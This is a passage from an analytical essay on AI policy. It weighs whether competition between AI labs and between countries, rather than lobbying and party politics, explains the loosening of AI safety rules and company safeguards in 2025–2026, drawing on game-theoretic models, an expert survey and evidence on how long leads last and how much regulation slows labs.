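The common rule in the table maximises the labs' joint payoff. It leaves out what customers gain from AI and what the rest of the world would lose in a catastrophe. So on these numbers, each of three labs that cared only about their own fortunes would want to take almost six years, provided the other two had to do the same. A lab that slowed down alone would achieve about a quarter of the benefit. A voluntary accord that does not limit speed, like the one six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, would not slow the race.

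### What Gan assumed and where the model breaks down

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the 50% research share, then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain racing at that speed, and how much slower the same labs would go under a common rule. It cannot predict how fast labs will race. Gan calls the numbers illustrative.

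The fit fails in two plausible cases, although the labs keep racing in both. With a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes 50% the labs' best choice. At the baseline strength, labs in a 9- or 12-month takeoff put 95% of their computing power into research, the most the model allows. The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the hazard externality alone then push labs past 50%. Surveys of AI researchers give medians below that threshold, at 5% to 10%. Gan replies that the model's figure is for a takeoff at full speed and should be higher than estimates that do not assume one. That seems fair, although it does not show how much higher the figure should be.

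The two models agree in their main cases that more competitors bring more danger. In Gan's baseline, two labs put 11% of their computing power into research and run a 53% risk, while four or five hit the 95% limit and run an 81% risk. They seem to disagree about openness. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, but in Gan's model labs slow to the pace of the common rule if each publishes its capability findings at once. The difference is in what the labs share. Knowing that a rival is close gives a lab a reason to hurry, while having the rival's methods means that neither can get ahead. (Gan also cites work by Fudenberg and Koh, who found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.)

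Armstrong and colleagues model teams that skimp on precautions in general, and Gan models labs that hurry with a fixed safety budget, so neither model describes a company loosening its safety framework. But Gan's results suggest that racing can offset part of any improvement in safety. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if labs kept their old speed. Instead, labs raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk ends up at 66%.

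### Why a government might not impose a common rule

A government could solve its own labs' problem by setting the common rule itself, but a race between countries can make it unwilling to.

A state has its own reasons to want its companies ahead, such as military strength, investment and tax revenue. It also bears only part of the danger that its companies create for the world. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies the same argument to firms and nations, and concludes that each does better by speeding up, whatever its competitors do. A small game with invented numbers shows that whether this is right depends on the payoffs.

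Two countries each choose strict or light rules for AI, and each starts with a payoff of 10. If only one has light rules, it gains 3 from its companies' lead and the other loses 3. Light rules also create danger, which lowers each country's payoff by d if one country has light rules and by 1.5d if both do. A second country with light rules adds less danger than the first because some of the disasters it might cause would have happened anyway. The table gives one country's payoff for three values of d.

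| One country's payoff | d = 2 | d = 4 | d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| It has light rules, the other strict | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| It has strict rules, the other light | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Both light | 7 | 4 | −2 |

With d = 2, each country does better with light rules whatever its rival does. It gets 11 instead of 10 against a strict rival, and 7 instead of 5 against a light one. Both countries therefore choose light rules and get 7 each, when they could have had 10 each with strict rules. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* uses that name for the AI race. The dilemma arises from the hazard externality, because a country that loosens its rules against a strict rival gains 3 and bears only 2 of the danger, while another 2 fall on its neighbour. If it bore all 4, loosening would not be worth it.

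With d = 4, each country does best by matching the other. Strict rules are the best reply to a strict rival (10 versus 9), and light rules are still the best reply to a light one (4 versus 3), so the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. With d = 8, strict rules are best whatever the other country does. Strict rules become the best reply to a strict rival once d exceeds 3, and to a light one once d exceeds 6. The three columns differ only in how much danger governments believe light rules create, since the value of the lead is the same in each.

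Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reached a similar result with a more careful model. Two states decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. A state that pauses can still win, later and safely, so the choice is more like one between light and strict rules than the word "pause" suggests. Suppose the states are equally matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. By their formulas, pausing is then the best reply to a rival's pause once the harm from losing control is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above about 8.9 times, a state should pause even if its rival races. If the loser would still keep 30% of the value, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while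 the other races to catch up.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more cautious because fear of losing control of AI is growing. They cite polls, warnings from experts, Biden's 2023 order and the Bletchley summit. The polls may well reflect a real change in public opinion. But Trump revoked the order in 2025 and later summits turned to investment, so their evidence about governments mostly predates this shift. They also acknowledge that they treat each country as a single rational player, although a governing party has elections to win and may choose what helps it in the short term.

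### How light rules spread between countries

In the middle column of the game, a country keeps its rules strict only while it expects the other to do the same. If its rival loosens for any reason, light rules become the best reply. The rival might have loosened because a party that dislikes regulation won an election, in which case racing would spread the loosening without having started it. If Britain and the EU relaxed their plans after the United States did, race pressure may explain their decisions without explaining the American one.

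Strict rules also achieve less when other countries have none. As MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out, the world may still be at risk if one country regulates AI with dangerous capabilities and others do not. In the game with d = 4, a country that stays strict while its rival regulates lightly reduces its danger by 2 but loses 3 in ground to the rival. The country's labs also come under pressure, because domestic rules cannot slow down their foreign rival.

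*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), another law article, calls the overall result the "Regulation Sacrifice". It argues that governments all profess support for responsible AI, but thinking of AI as an arms race leads them to deregulate at home and commit to little abroad. The policy institute Chatham House gives Britain as an example. Instead of passing the AI rules it had promised, the government focused on winning American investment and making its business environment more like that of the United States. Chatham House suggests that middle powers in general are less willing to adopt strict rules because they worry about their access to the most advanced technology. This pressure differs from the one in the game, because Britain is hardly trying to beat the United States, and a country that depends on foreign labs might relax its rules even if those labs had no rival.

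### What experts think about the danger of racing

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. It covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity of only those they knew about. One was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. Sixty-eight experts reported expertise in this risk.

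For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Competitive dynamics averaged 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. The experts put its chance of causing catastrophic harm at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if companies and governments did nothing new, and at about 7% with pragmatic, affordable measures, one of the largest drops in the survey. So they do not seem to regard racing as beyond control, although Saeri and colleagues left the measures vague and the experts may have imagined quite different ones. When all the experts, whatever their field, picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not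 among the five chosen most often.

Saeri and colleagues also asked experts how vulnerable governance bodies (such as governments, regulators and standards organisations) and other groups are to each risk. In the written comments, one expert called governance bodies highly vulnerable to competitive dynamics, because a change in the political climate can redirect an institute such as CAISI and because racing encourages companies to lobby for deregulation. Another, writing about the separate risk of governance failure, objected to treating these bodies as its victims because they are responsible for it.

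Saeri and colleagues conclude from the experts' ratings and comments that developers and governance bodies are "at risk of weakening together rather than compensating for one another". This is almost exactly the common-cause view, but it is their interpretation. The survey had no question about whether company safeguards and regulation fail at the same time. In the survey, "vulnerable" meant exposed and sensitive to harm, so a high score for regulators would not mean that they are likely to loosen their rules. Part of the reasoning also concerns companies that press governments for weaker rules, which would be a cascade from one layer to the other rather than a common cause.

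The panel also has weaknesses. Its members specialise in AI risk, some nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may worry more than other experts do. In earlier forecasting studies, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The experts also answered in late 2025, after most of that year's policy changes, so their views don't count as a successful prediction. The survey shows that many well-informed people take racing seriously as a danger, but it is weak evidence that racing loosens both company safeguards and regulation.

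### What should happen if the view is right

If labs and governments respond to the same rivals, company safeguards and regulation should both loosen soon after a competitor gains ground. A lab can rewrite its safety framework in a day, while a parliament may need a year or more to amend a law, so a gap of some months between the two would be only weak evidence against this view. If party politics were the main cause, changes in the rules would follow elections instead.

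If this view is right, safeguards should also loosen more where competitive pressure is stronger. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that can see its rivals' progress takes less care as the nearest one catches up, so labs with a close competitor should loosen their safeguards more than a lab with a comfortable lead. Rules on the most capable models should weaken more than rules that have little effect on who leads, such as those on software that sorts job applicants. Countries with labs near the frontier should feel more pressure to weaken their rules than countries with none, unless the latter depend on access to foreign models.

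Finally, company safeguards and regulation should both tighten again when the race eases, for example because one side falls far behind or because the rivals accept a limit that binds them all. Lobbying would continue, since it can benefit even a company without rivals. This is probably the hardest prediction to test, because the AI race has so far given few signs of easing. Growing fear of AI can also produce stricter rules while the race is as intense as ever, as a higher d does in the game. One such episode would show only that fear had outweighed race pressure in that case. But if companies and governments repeatedly tightened their safeguards while the race was speeding up, it would be hard to maintain that racing is the main influence on their decisions.

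## The view that lobbying and party politics, not racing, loosened the rules

Companies fight costly rules in plenty of industries where nobody is racing China, and American conservatives have long opposed many kinds of regulation. On this view, those two facts explain most of the loosening of the rules in 2025, and the race is mainly the argument that companies and politicians used to justify it.

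The dates give this view some support. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's AI order. R1 can hardly have prompted the revocation, which Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform. But David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, later cited R1 as proof that Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

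### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry has enough influence to make policy serve it at the public's expense. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about capture in AI policy. The paper defines capture by its outcome, so a meeting or a donation does not prove capture unless the resulting policy harms the public.

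The usual explanation is that a few companies gain a lot from weak rules, while the harm is spread across everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a testing law would cost each of five labs $100 million a year and spare 300 million people an average of $5 each in expected harm. The law would be worth having because it would prevent $1.5 billion of harm for $500 million. But each lab would have a strong reason to lobby against it, while few people would write to a senator over $5. The labs would have this lobbying advantage even if none of them cared who was ahead in the AI race.

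Regulatory capture can add rules as well as remove them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that industry may steer safety regulation to its own advantage. For instance, a licence requirement could benefit a large lab if its smaller competitors cannot afford to comply. This makes the capture theory hard to refute, because it fits both companies that ask for licences and companies that oppose them.

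In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold add competition between countries. In their model, a government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, and the government then steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. Companies can also leave the market. When there are several countries, companies can exploit differences between national rules, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. A government that tries to prevent evasion by insisting on its own rules risks fragmentation, in which companies have to build separate products for each market. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat this trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation as the central problem for governments.

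Lancieri and colleagues read Executive Order 14179, Trump's January 2025 order on AI leadership, as a decisive move towards the interests of American industry. The order does seem to have helped industry. But governments in their model also compete for investment, which might lead a government to issue the same order without any industry capture.

### How regulation came to look like an obstacle

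The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that companies supported regulation only while it was hypothetical. In 2023 they said they were worried about safety and favoured rules. But in 2024, much of the industry fought SB 1047, a bill passed by California legislators that would have required basic documentation and review from developers of the largest models. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic also opposed it at first, then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Transformer reports that a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

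Eight Democratic members of Congress also wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, a fellow Democrat, that the bill might harm California's economy, and Newsom vetoed it. According to AI Now, this fight made it normal to treat regulation and innovation as opposites. That argument had already defeated a frontier safety bill in a state run by Democrats before Trump returned to office.

AI Now does not attribute the later drift in the European Union to lobbying alone. Its critical account lists a rightward shift in elections, pressure from Trump, and a growing tendency to treat AI as a security matter, which sounds a lot like race pressure between countries.

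### Is China running the same race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, made the best-known case against the race story in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes it at length. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. Many people who promote the story would gain from the investment or light regulation it justifies. The real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, is mainly between American companies.

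Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in September 2025 that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that most of their influential advisers doubted it was close. They also reported that the government was promoting the use of AI across the economy, was working on a general AI law, and had shown no sign of a state crash programme to build AGI. Transformer adds that the government had made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, but its article draws on a joint paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh and so is not independent support. However, China's 2026 five-year plan mentions exploring paths to general AI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build it.

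This is good evidence that the Chinese state is not sprinting towards superintelligence, but much weaker evidence against the more modest claim that Chinese companies are close behind American ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which opposes the race argument, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. There can be a contest for customers and influence even if neither government believes in AGI.

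The story of a race can also affect policy without being true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further than Ó hÉigeartaigh and argue that the race with China is not worth running.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is consistent with half of the common-cause view, because a race between American labs could still weaken their own safeguards. He disputes the other half, that a separate race between countries was pushing governments in the same direction. On his account, the pressure reached Washington through the companies, as a cascade.

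### What OpenAI and Google asked for in March 2025

The White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan until March 15, 2025. OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies work with the Commerce Department on testing and national security "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, they would get relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. OpenAI specifically asked for preemption of state rules on frontier model security, and gave SB 1047 as its example. Such rules are the closest in purpose to the labs' own safety frameworks.

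OpenAI argued that China would gain if American companies had to follow burdensome state laws, which are easier to enforce against them than against Chinese companies. It also used competition with China to justify its other requests, on data centres, government purchasing and the right to train on copyrighted work. Because OpenAI used the argument for so many requests, it is little help in working out which rules would really make the company lose its lead.

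Google, in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025), complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". It asked for:

- federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models;
- no liability for developers when customers misuse a model;
- American opposition to disclosure rules that would reveal trade secrets;
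- voluntary federal tests of dangerous capabilities, which other countries would accept instead of running their own.

Fortune (2025) noted that Google would accept federal regulation of specific uses of AI. But Google also wrote that governments should generally not set regulatory checkpoints on model development, which would rule out most laws aimed at frontier labs.

Two years earlier, in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told senators that government intervention would be "critical" and proposed licences, tests before release and a new agency, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. In May 2025, at a hearing on beating China, Altman said that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, guesses in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman was representing OpenAI's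 business and fitting in with the mood.

The contrast is real but easy to overstate. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024, finds that witnesses were already appealing to national rivalry and the needs of small businesses. IBM's Christina Montgomery, for example, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of the technology rather than the technology itself.

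By 2025 OpenAI faced both stronger competitors and a government that disliked regulation, so either racing or politics could explain its change of position. Later events slightly favour the political explanation. In September 2026, after the same administration had begun to review new models, Altman called its voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Competition had not eased by then, but the government's attitude had changed. However, Altman was praising a voluntary review, not the compulsory approval he had rejected.

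The companies' March filings cannot have caused the January revocation. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that the administration was already dismantling Biden's policies when the companies wrote, and Google welcomed the change in its filing. The filings may have influenced the Action Plan's advice on state AI laws, but in July the Senate rejected the companies' request that Congress preempt such laws.

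### Money and personnel

Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each donated $1 million to Trump's inauguration, according to Transformer. Altman and several other executives and investors each gave the same amount personally. The fund raised a record $239 million, so the six companies supplied about 2.5% of it. Gifts of that size probably bought goodwill and access, but they are unlikely to have bought a policy that the party had already promised the summer before.

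Much larger sums came later. In August 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections). It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda. Meta set up two super PACs, one for California and one for state candidates elsewhere. All this money arrived after the Senate vote, so it cannot have caused the changes of early 2025, though it could make legislators more cautious about new rules in 2026. The totals cover only the industry's side, so they do not show whether it outspent supporters of regulation, or by how much.

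Appointments may have mattered more than donations. Sacks was an investor in several AI companies, Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies data and software to AI developers. Officials with these backgrounds might sincerely share the industry's opinions, in which case nobody had to lobby them very hard. (Transformer has ties of its own to declare. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.)

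### The party-political explanation

Biden's administration feared China too. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with his senior officials came back to China. His administration responded by restricting exports of advanced chips, and it also required labs to report on their most powerful models. Trump's administration kept describing AI as a race but dropped the reporting requirement. If both governments believed in the race and only one loosened the rules, something else must explain at least part of the difference, and the change of party is the obvious candidate.

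The two administrations also meant different things by winning. Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI, and for Sacks victory meant that the world would run on American technology. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that by September 2025 the administration was planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. A government that had relaxed its safety rules mainly out of fear of Chinese AI would be unlikely to allow such sales. Sacks's answer was that Chinese AI should depend on American chips, but that is closer to an export strategy than to a race for the most powerful model.

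Some Republicans had reasons to dislike AI regulation that did not involve speed. The party's 2024 platform said Biden's order imposed left-wing ideas on AI, and Executive Order 14179 told officials to remove ideological bias. Commerce Secretary Lutnick made a similar complaint about censorship. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz opened an investigation into whether an AI nonprofit had misused public money. AI Now describes the investigation as part of a Republican effort against groups that support laws like SB 1047.

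The administration also opposed foreign rules. According to AI Now, its message at Davos, Paris and Munich in early 2025 was that global regulation was an economic attack on American companies. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said it would threaten AI safety if any other country set the global standard. Distrust of international bodies helps to explain why the United States refused the Paris declaration, which would have placed no burden on American labs. Companies wanted something similar. Google had asked Washington to deter foreign restrictions on AI, so the two explanations overlap here.

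Party politics does not explain everything either. Almost every Republican senator voted to keep state AI laws, and Democrats helped defeat SB 1047. The administration also continued antitrust cases against Google and Meta, which counts against the view that the technology industry simply captured it. AI Now argues that the cases target online platforms' power to censor and leave AI alone. If so, they are another sign of the party's own priorities.

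### Would a company without rivals lobby as hard?

Someone who thinks the race weakens both company safeguards and government regulation could accept nearly all of this and still argue that race pressure reaches government through lobbying. On this view, labs that fear their rivals ask for lighter rules, and politicians grant them. But if a company with no rivals would lobby too, racing explains only part of the lobbying.

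A lab would have a financial reason to fight a costly law even without competitors, though racing strengthens that reason, possibly by a lot. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a law would cost a lab $100 million a year, plus $400 million a year in business lost to competitors that the law does not cover. It would be worth spending up to $500 million a year to defeat the law. Without competitors, it would still be worth spending up to $100 million.

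A safety law puts a lab at a disadvantage only against competitors the law doesn't bind. A federal law would bind every American lab, and in Gan's model, labs that race each other would all be better off under such a rule. The race between American labs therefore does little to explain why they fought binding rules. They may have feared losing ground to labs in China, doubted that the danger was serious, or wanted to avoid the expense.

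Companies in the supposed race also ask for opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", while Nvidia argued that America wins by sharing its technology. Both may be sincere, but Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and Nvidia wants to sell to them, so their positions fit their business interests better than they fit any shared view of how to beat China.

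Privacy regulation offers a comparison from outside frontier AI. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Facebook had no close rival among American social networks at the time. Lancieri and colleagues also say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented enforcement of the EU's main privacy law. Ireland had its own reason to be lenient, because it was competing to keep the companies' European headquarters for the jobs and tax revenue, but it was not racing to build anything.

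These companies did have some competitors, and nobody measured how hard they would have lobbied without competition. The privacy case still shows that dominant companies resist rules, and cite China as a reason, without a race like the one between frontier labs. We can't tell from it how much of the lobbying on AI would remain if the race stopped.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues that weak regulation led to the race rather than the reverse. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he says it is the companies' fault "that we have the race condition in the first place", because they spent years stalling broad regulation. He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This is plausible for the race between American labs, since a common rule would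 have reduced what each could gain by hurrying. It is less convincing for the rivalry with China, which an American law would not have bound. Even companies that wanted a law might also have failed to get one through Congress.

Even if lobbying rather than racing loosened the rules, company safeguards and regulation are still linked. The same executives decide how much to spend on their own safety tests and how hard to fight a law that would require them. If they find safety too expensive, they have a reason to cut the tests and oppose the law. Safeguards and regulation could then weaken together without any race, because the companies want to save money.

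## The view that lighter rules and faster development are the safer course

Many supporters of the 2025 changes do not think they made the world less safe, though people who blame racing and people who blame lobbying mostly agree that they did. The supporters think that early AI rules prevented little harm and slowed American companies, so loosening them removed a burden. If they are right, race pressure may have led governments to loosen rules without weakening any important protection.

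### The arguments of Vance, Sacks and the Action Plan

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (reprinted in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025). According to The Washington Times (2025), he said that building power plants and chip factories would win the AI future. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a supportive opinion piece, also quotes him as denying that all safety concerns "go out the window".

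The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praises the speech for rejecting the precautionary principle, which holds back a new technology until its makers can show that it is safe. The institute prefers permissionless innovation, which lets people try things and deals with harm when it appears. On this view, early rules lock in guesses about which systems will be dangerous. The provisional computing threshold in Biden's order shows the problem, because developers keep learning to get the same capability from less computation, and a fixed threshold therefore misses increasingly capable models. Permissionless innovation works best when people can correct their mistakes, as they can with most software, and is much less reassuring for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

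Vance also urged governments to be suspicious when large incumbents ask for safety rules that might keep out smaller competitors. Sacks later accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to push for such rules.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a post in which Sacks cited R1 as proof that Trump was right to revoke Biden's order and complained that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". That complaint is hard to reconcile with the order's light reporting duty. It makes more sense as a fear of later rules. The Action Plan raised a similar concern, arguing that AI was too important to smother in bureaucracy at such an early stage.

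The argument about safety and liberty centers on China. Vance said in Paris that authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance, and warned allies against working with them. If China led, its government would have more influence over what the world's AI systems censor and how carefully developers test them. An American lead with weak rules might then be safer than a Chinese lead, even if it were more dangerous than an American lead with strong rules. Anthropic makes a related argument against pausing unilaterally.

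Supporters of faster development also expect innovation to produce defences. A model that helps attackers find flaws in software can also help the software's owner fix them first.

### One national standard instead of fifty

Someone who thinks AI needs regulation can still support preemption of state rules. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a rule that California imposes on training affects customers in Texas, who cannot vote for California's legislators. Each state bears only part of the burden of its own rules, much as a racing lab bears only part of the danger it creates. A state may therefore regulate more strictly than the country as a whole would choose to.

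Compliance also has fixed costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each separate set of rules costs a company $1 million a year, whatever the company's size. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend 5% of it on a single national law and 50% on ten different state laws. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend only 0.05% even on the ten state laws. Banking offers some real evidence of this effect. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the sector's costs by over $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share.

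Complying with ten state laws costs ten times as much as complying with one only if each law requires separate work. If states copy each other's laws, or companies follow the strictest law everywhere, the total is much closer to the cost of complying with one. Rules for frontier labs can also spare start-ups by applying only to very large models, as Biden's order did.

The argument for a single standard works only if there is one, and the House's moratorium would have suspended state laws without putting a general federal law in their place. The worry about locking in early guesses also applies to the moratorium, because a ten-year ban is itself an early guess. States can at least try different rules and drop the bad ones. The national standard that the administration asked Congress for in March 2026 would be a better answer to the patchwork of state laws, provided it does more than cancel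 them. A national limit on how fast labs develop more capable models could even be the common rule that the racing labs in Gan's model would prefer.

### Abiri's three premises

Gilad Abiri, the law professor who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, does not dispute that countries are racing. The article asks instead whether dropping safety rules would help a country win, and argues that this makes sense only if three premises hold:

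- A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
- Rules slow companies enough to matter in the race.
- Getting ahead brings more security than hasty development takes away.

Abiri thinks that all three are false. The evidence is uneven, and since late 2025 some of it has moved in each direction.

### Does a lead last?

Abiri notes that the gap has shrunk on individual tests as well as in overall performance. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 24.3 to 1.6 percentage points during 2024. Abiri writes that leads disappear because training gets cheaper, companies publish their models, researchers change jobs, and hackers steal secrets. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million on training to match a model from OpenAI, although its total development costs were probably much higher.

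Newer figures also show a short lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes models whose weights anyone can download and measures how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag for 2026 as a whole at four months.

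Some estimates are longer. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, in Freedom Frequency, gives American labs a lead of six to nine months. Raschka notes that labs may also have stronger unreleased models. All these figures are still in months rather than years, so Abiri's first point holds up well for models.

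China is well behind the United States in AI hardware. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment on the roofs, and from that how many Huawei chips it probably held. They put its computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind it until at least 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

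One site is not enough to judge a whole country. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips for one lab to match the Americans. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to equal Horinger. This suggests that China had not yet concentrated that many chips in one place, though a lab could use several sites.

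Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the American advantage in total computing power at about nine to one. A leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, and Parrack guesses that this could make its research 1.9 times as fast. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that a country with more computing power can put more AI systems to work, even if a rival's models are just as good. These are good replies to Abiri, who treats the narrowing gap between models as a sign that American resources bring no lasting advantage.

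But they give little support to looser safety rules. The lead in hardware comes largely from better chips and export controls, and repealing a duty to report test results does not produce more chips. Faster permits for power plants and data centres, which the Action Plan also recommended, would help more. Parrack even argues that the lead is large enough to let the United States slow its research. Hardware also has limits as a source of influence. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that Chinese models can also spread by running on American chips.

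To settle the first premise, researchers would need to compare the labs' unreleased models and learn whether a lead grows once AI does much of the research. If it does, a lead of a few months might be decisive. Abiri acknowledges that sacrificing safety rules for a year of superiority might be rational if that year brought decisive strategic benefits.

### How much do rules slow a lab?

How much a rule shrinks the American lead depends on whether it delays releases or research. If a required test held up every American release by 30 days, a 93-day lead in released models would fall to 63 days and stay there. If rules instead made American research 10% slower, the same lead would disappear in about two and a half years, or in about 25 years if research were only 1% slower. These figures hold only if Chinese labs would otherwise advance at the same pace as American labs and learn nothing from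 American models. If they do learn from them, slowing American labs also slows Chinese labs to some degree, and the lead shrinks less.

Most of Abiri's evidence on this premise comes from outside AI. American regulators' median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Britain's financial regulator let companies test products under supervision, and cut the time to authorise them by 40%. Both cases show that good regulation can be faster than bad regulation, but neither includes a comparison with no review at all. A ten-month review would also be more than three times as long as Kimi's current lag.

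Abiri's environmental examples are even less comparable to AI. California's rules on car emissions encouraged companies to build electric cars, and a review of research found that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness. An emissions rule rewards companies for inventing a cleaner product. A duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities might encourage better tests, but it is less obvious that it would lead to better models.

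Some of the evidence that seems most relevant to AI is weaker than it looks. Abiri presents an investor survey as early data from AI-specific regulation, but the survey was about the market for digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. IBM reported that new standards for tracking data cut the time needed to clear data from outside suppliers by 58%, but this is a company's account of its own data management and provides little evidence about the cost of a law on frontier models.

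China provides a more direct test because since August 2023 it has required security assessments of generative AI services before companies offer them to the public. Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for roughly six months, about twice Kimi's current lag. Abiri reports that once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models passed within weeks. By March 2025, 346 services had completed registration. The rules did not stop Chinese labs from narrowing the gap with American ones, though the labs might have narrowed it faster without them. The assessments also cover political content, which an American safety test would not, and they delay public launches more than research.

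Carelessness also slows development. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. Tests that prevented such setbacks would make up for some, and perhaps all, of the delay that testing causes. One lab's setbacks in one year do not show how often that would happen, or whether legally required tests would have caught the problems.

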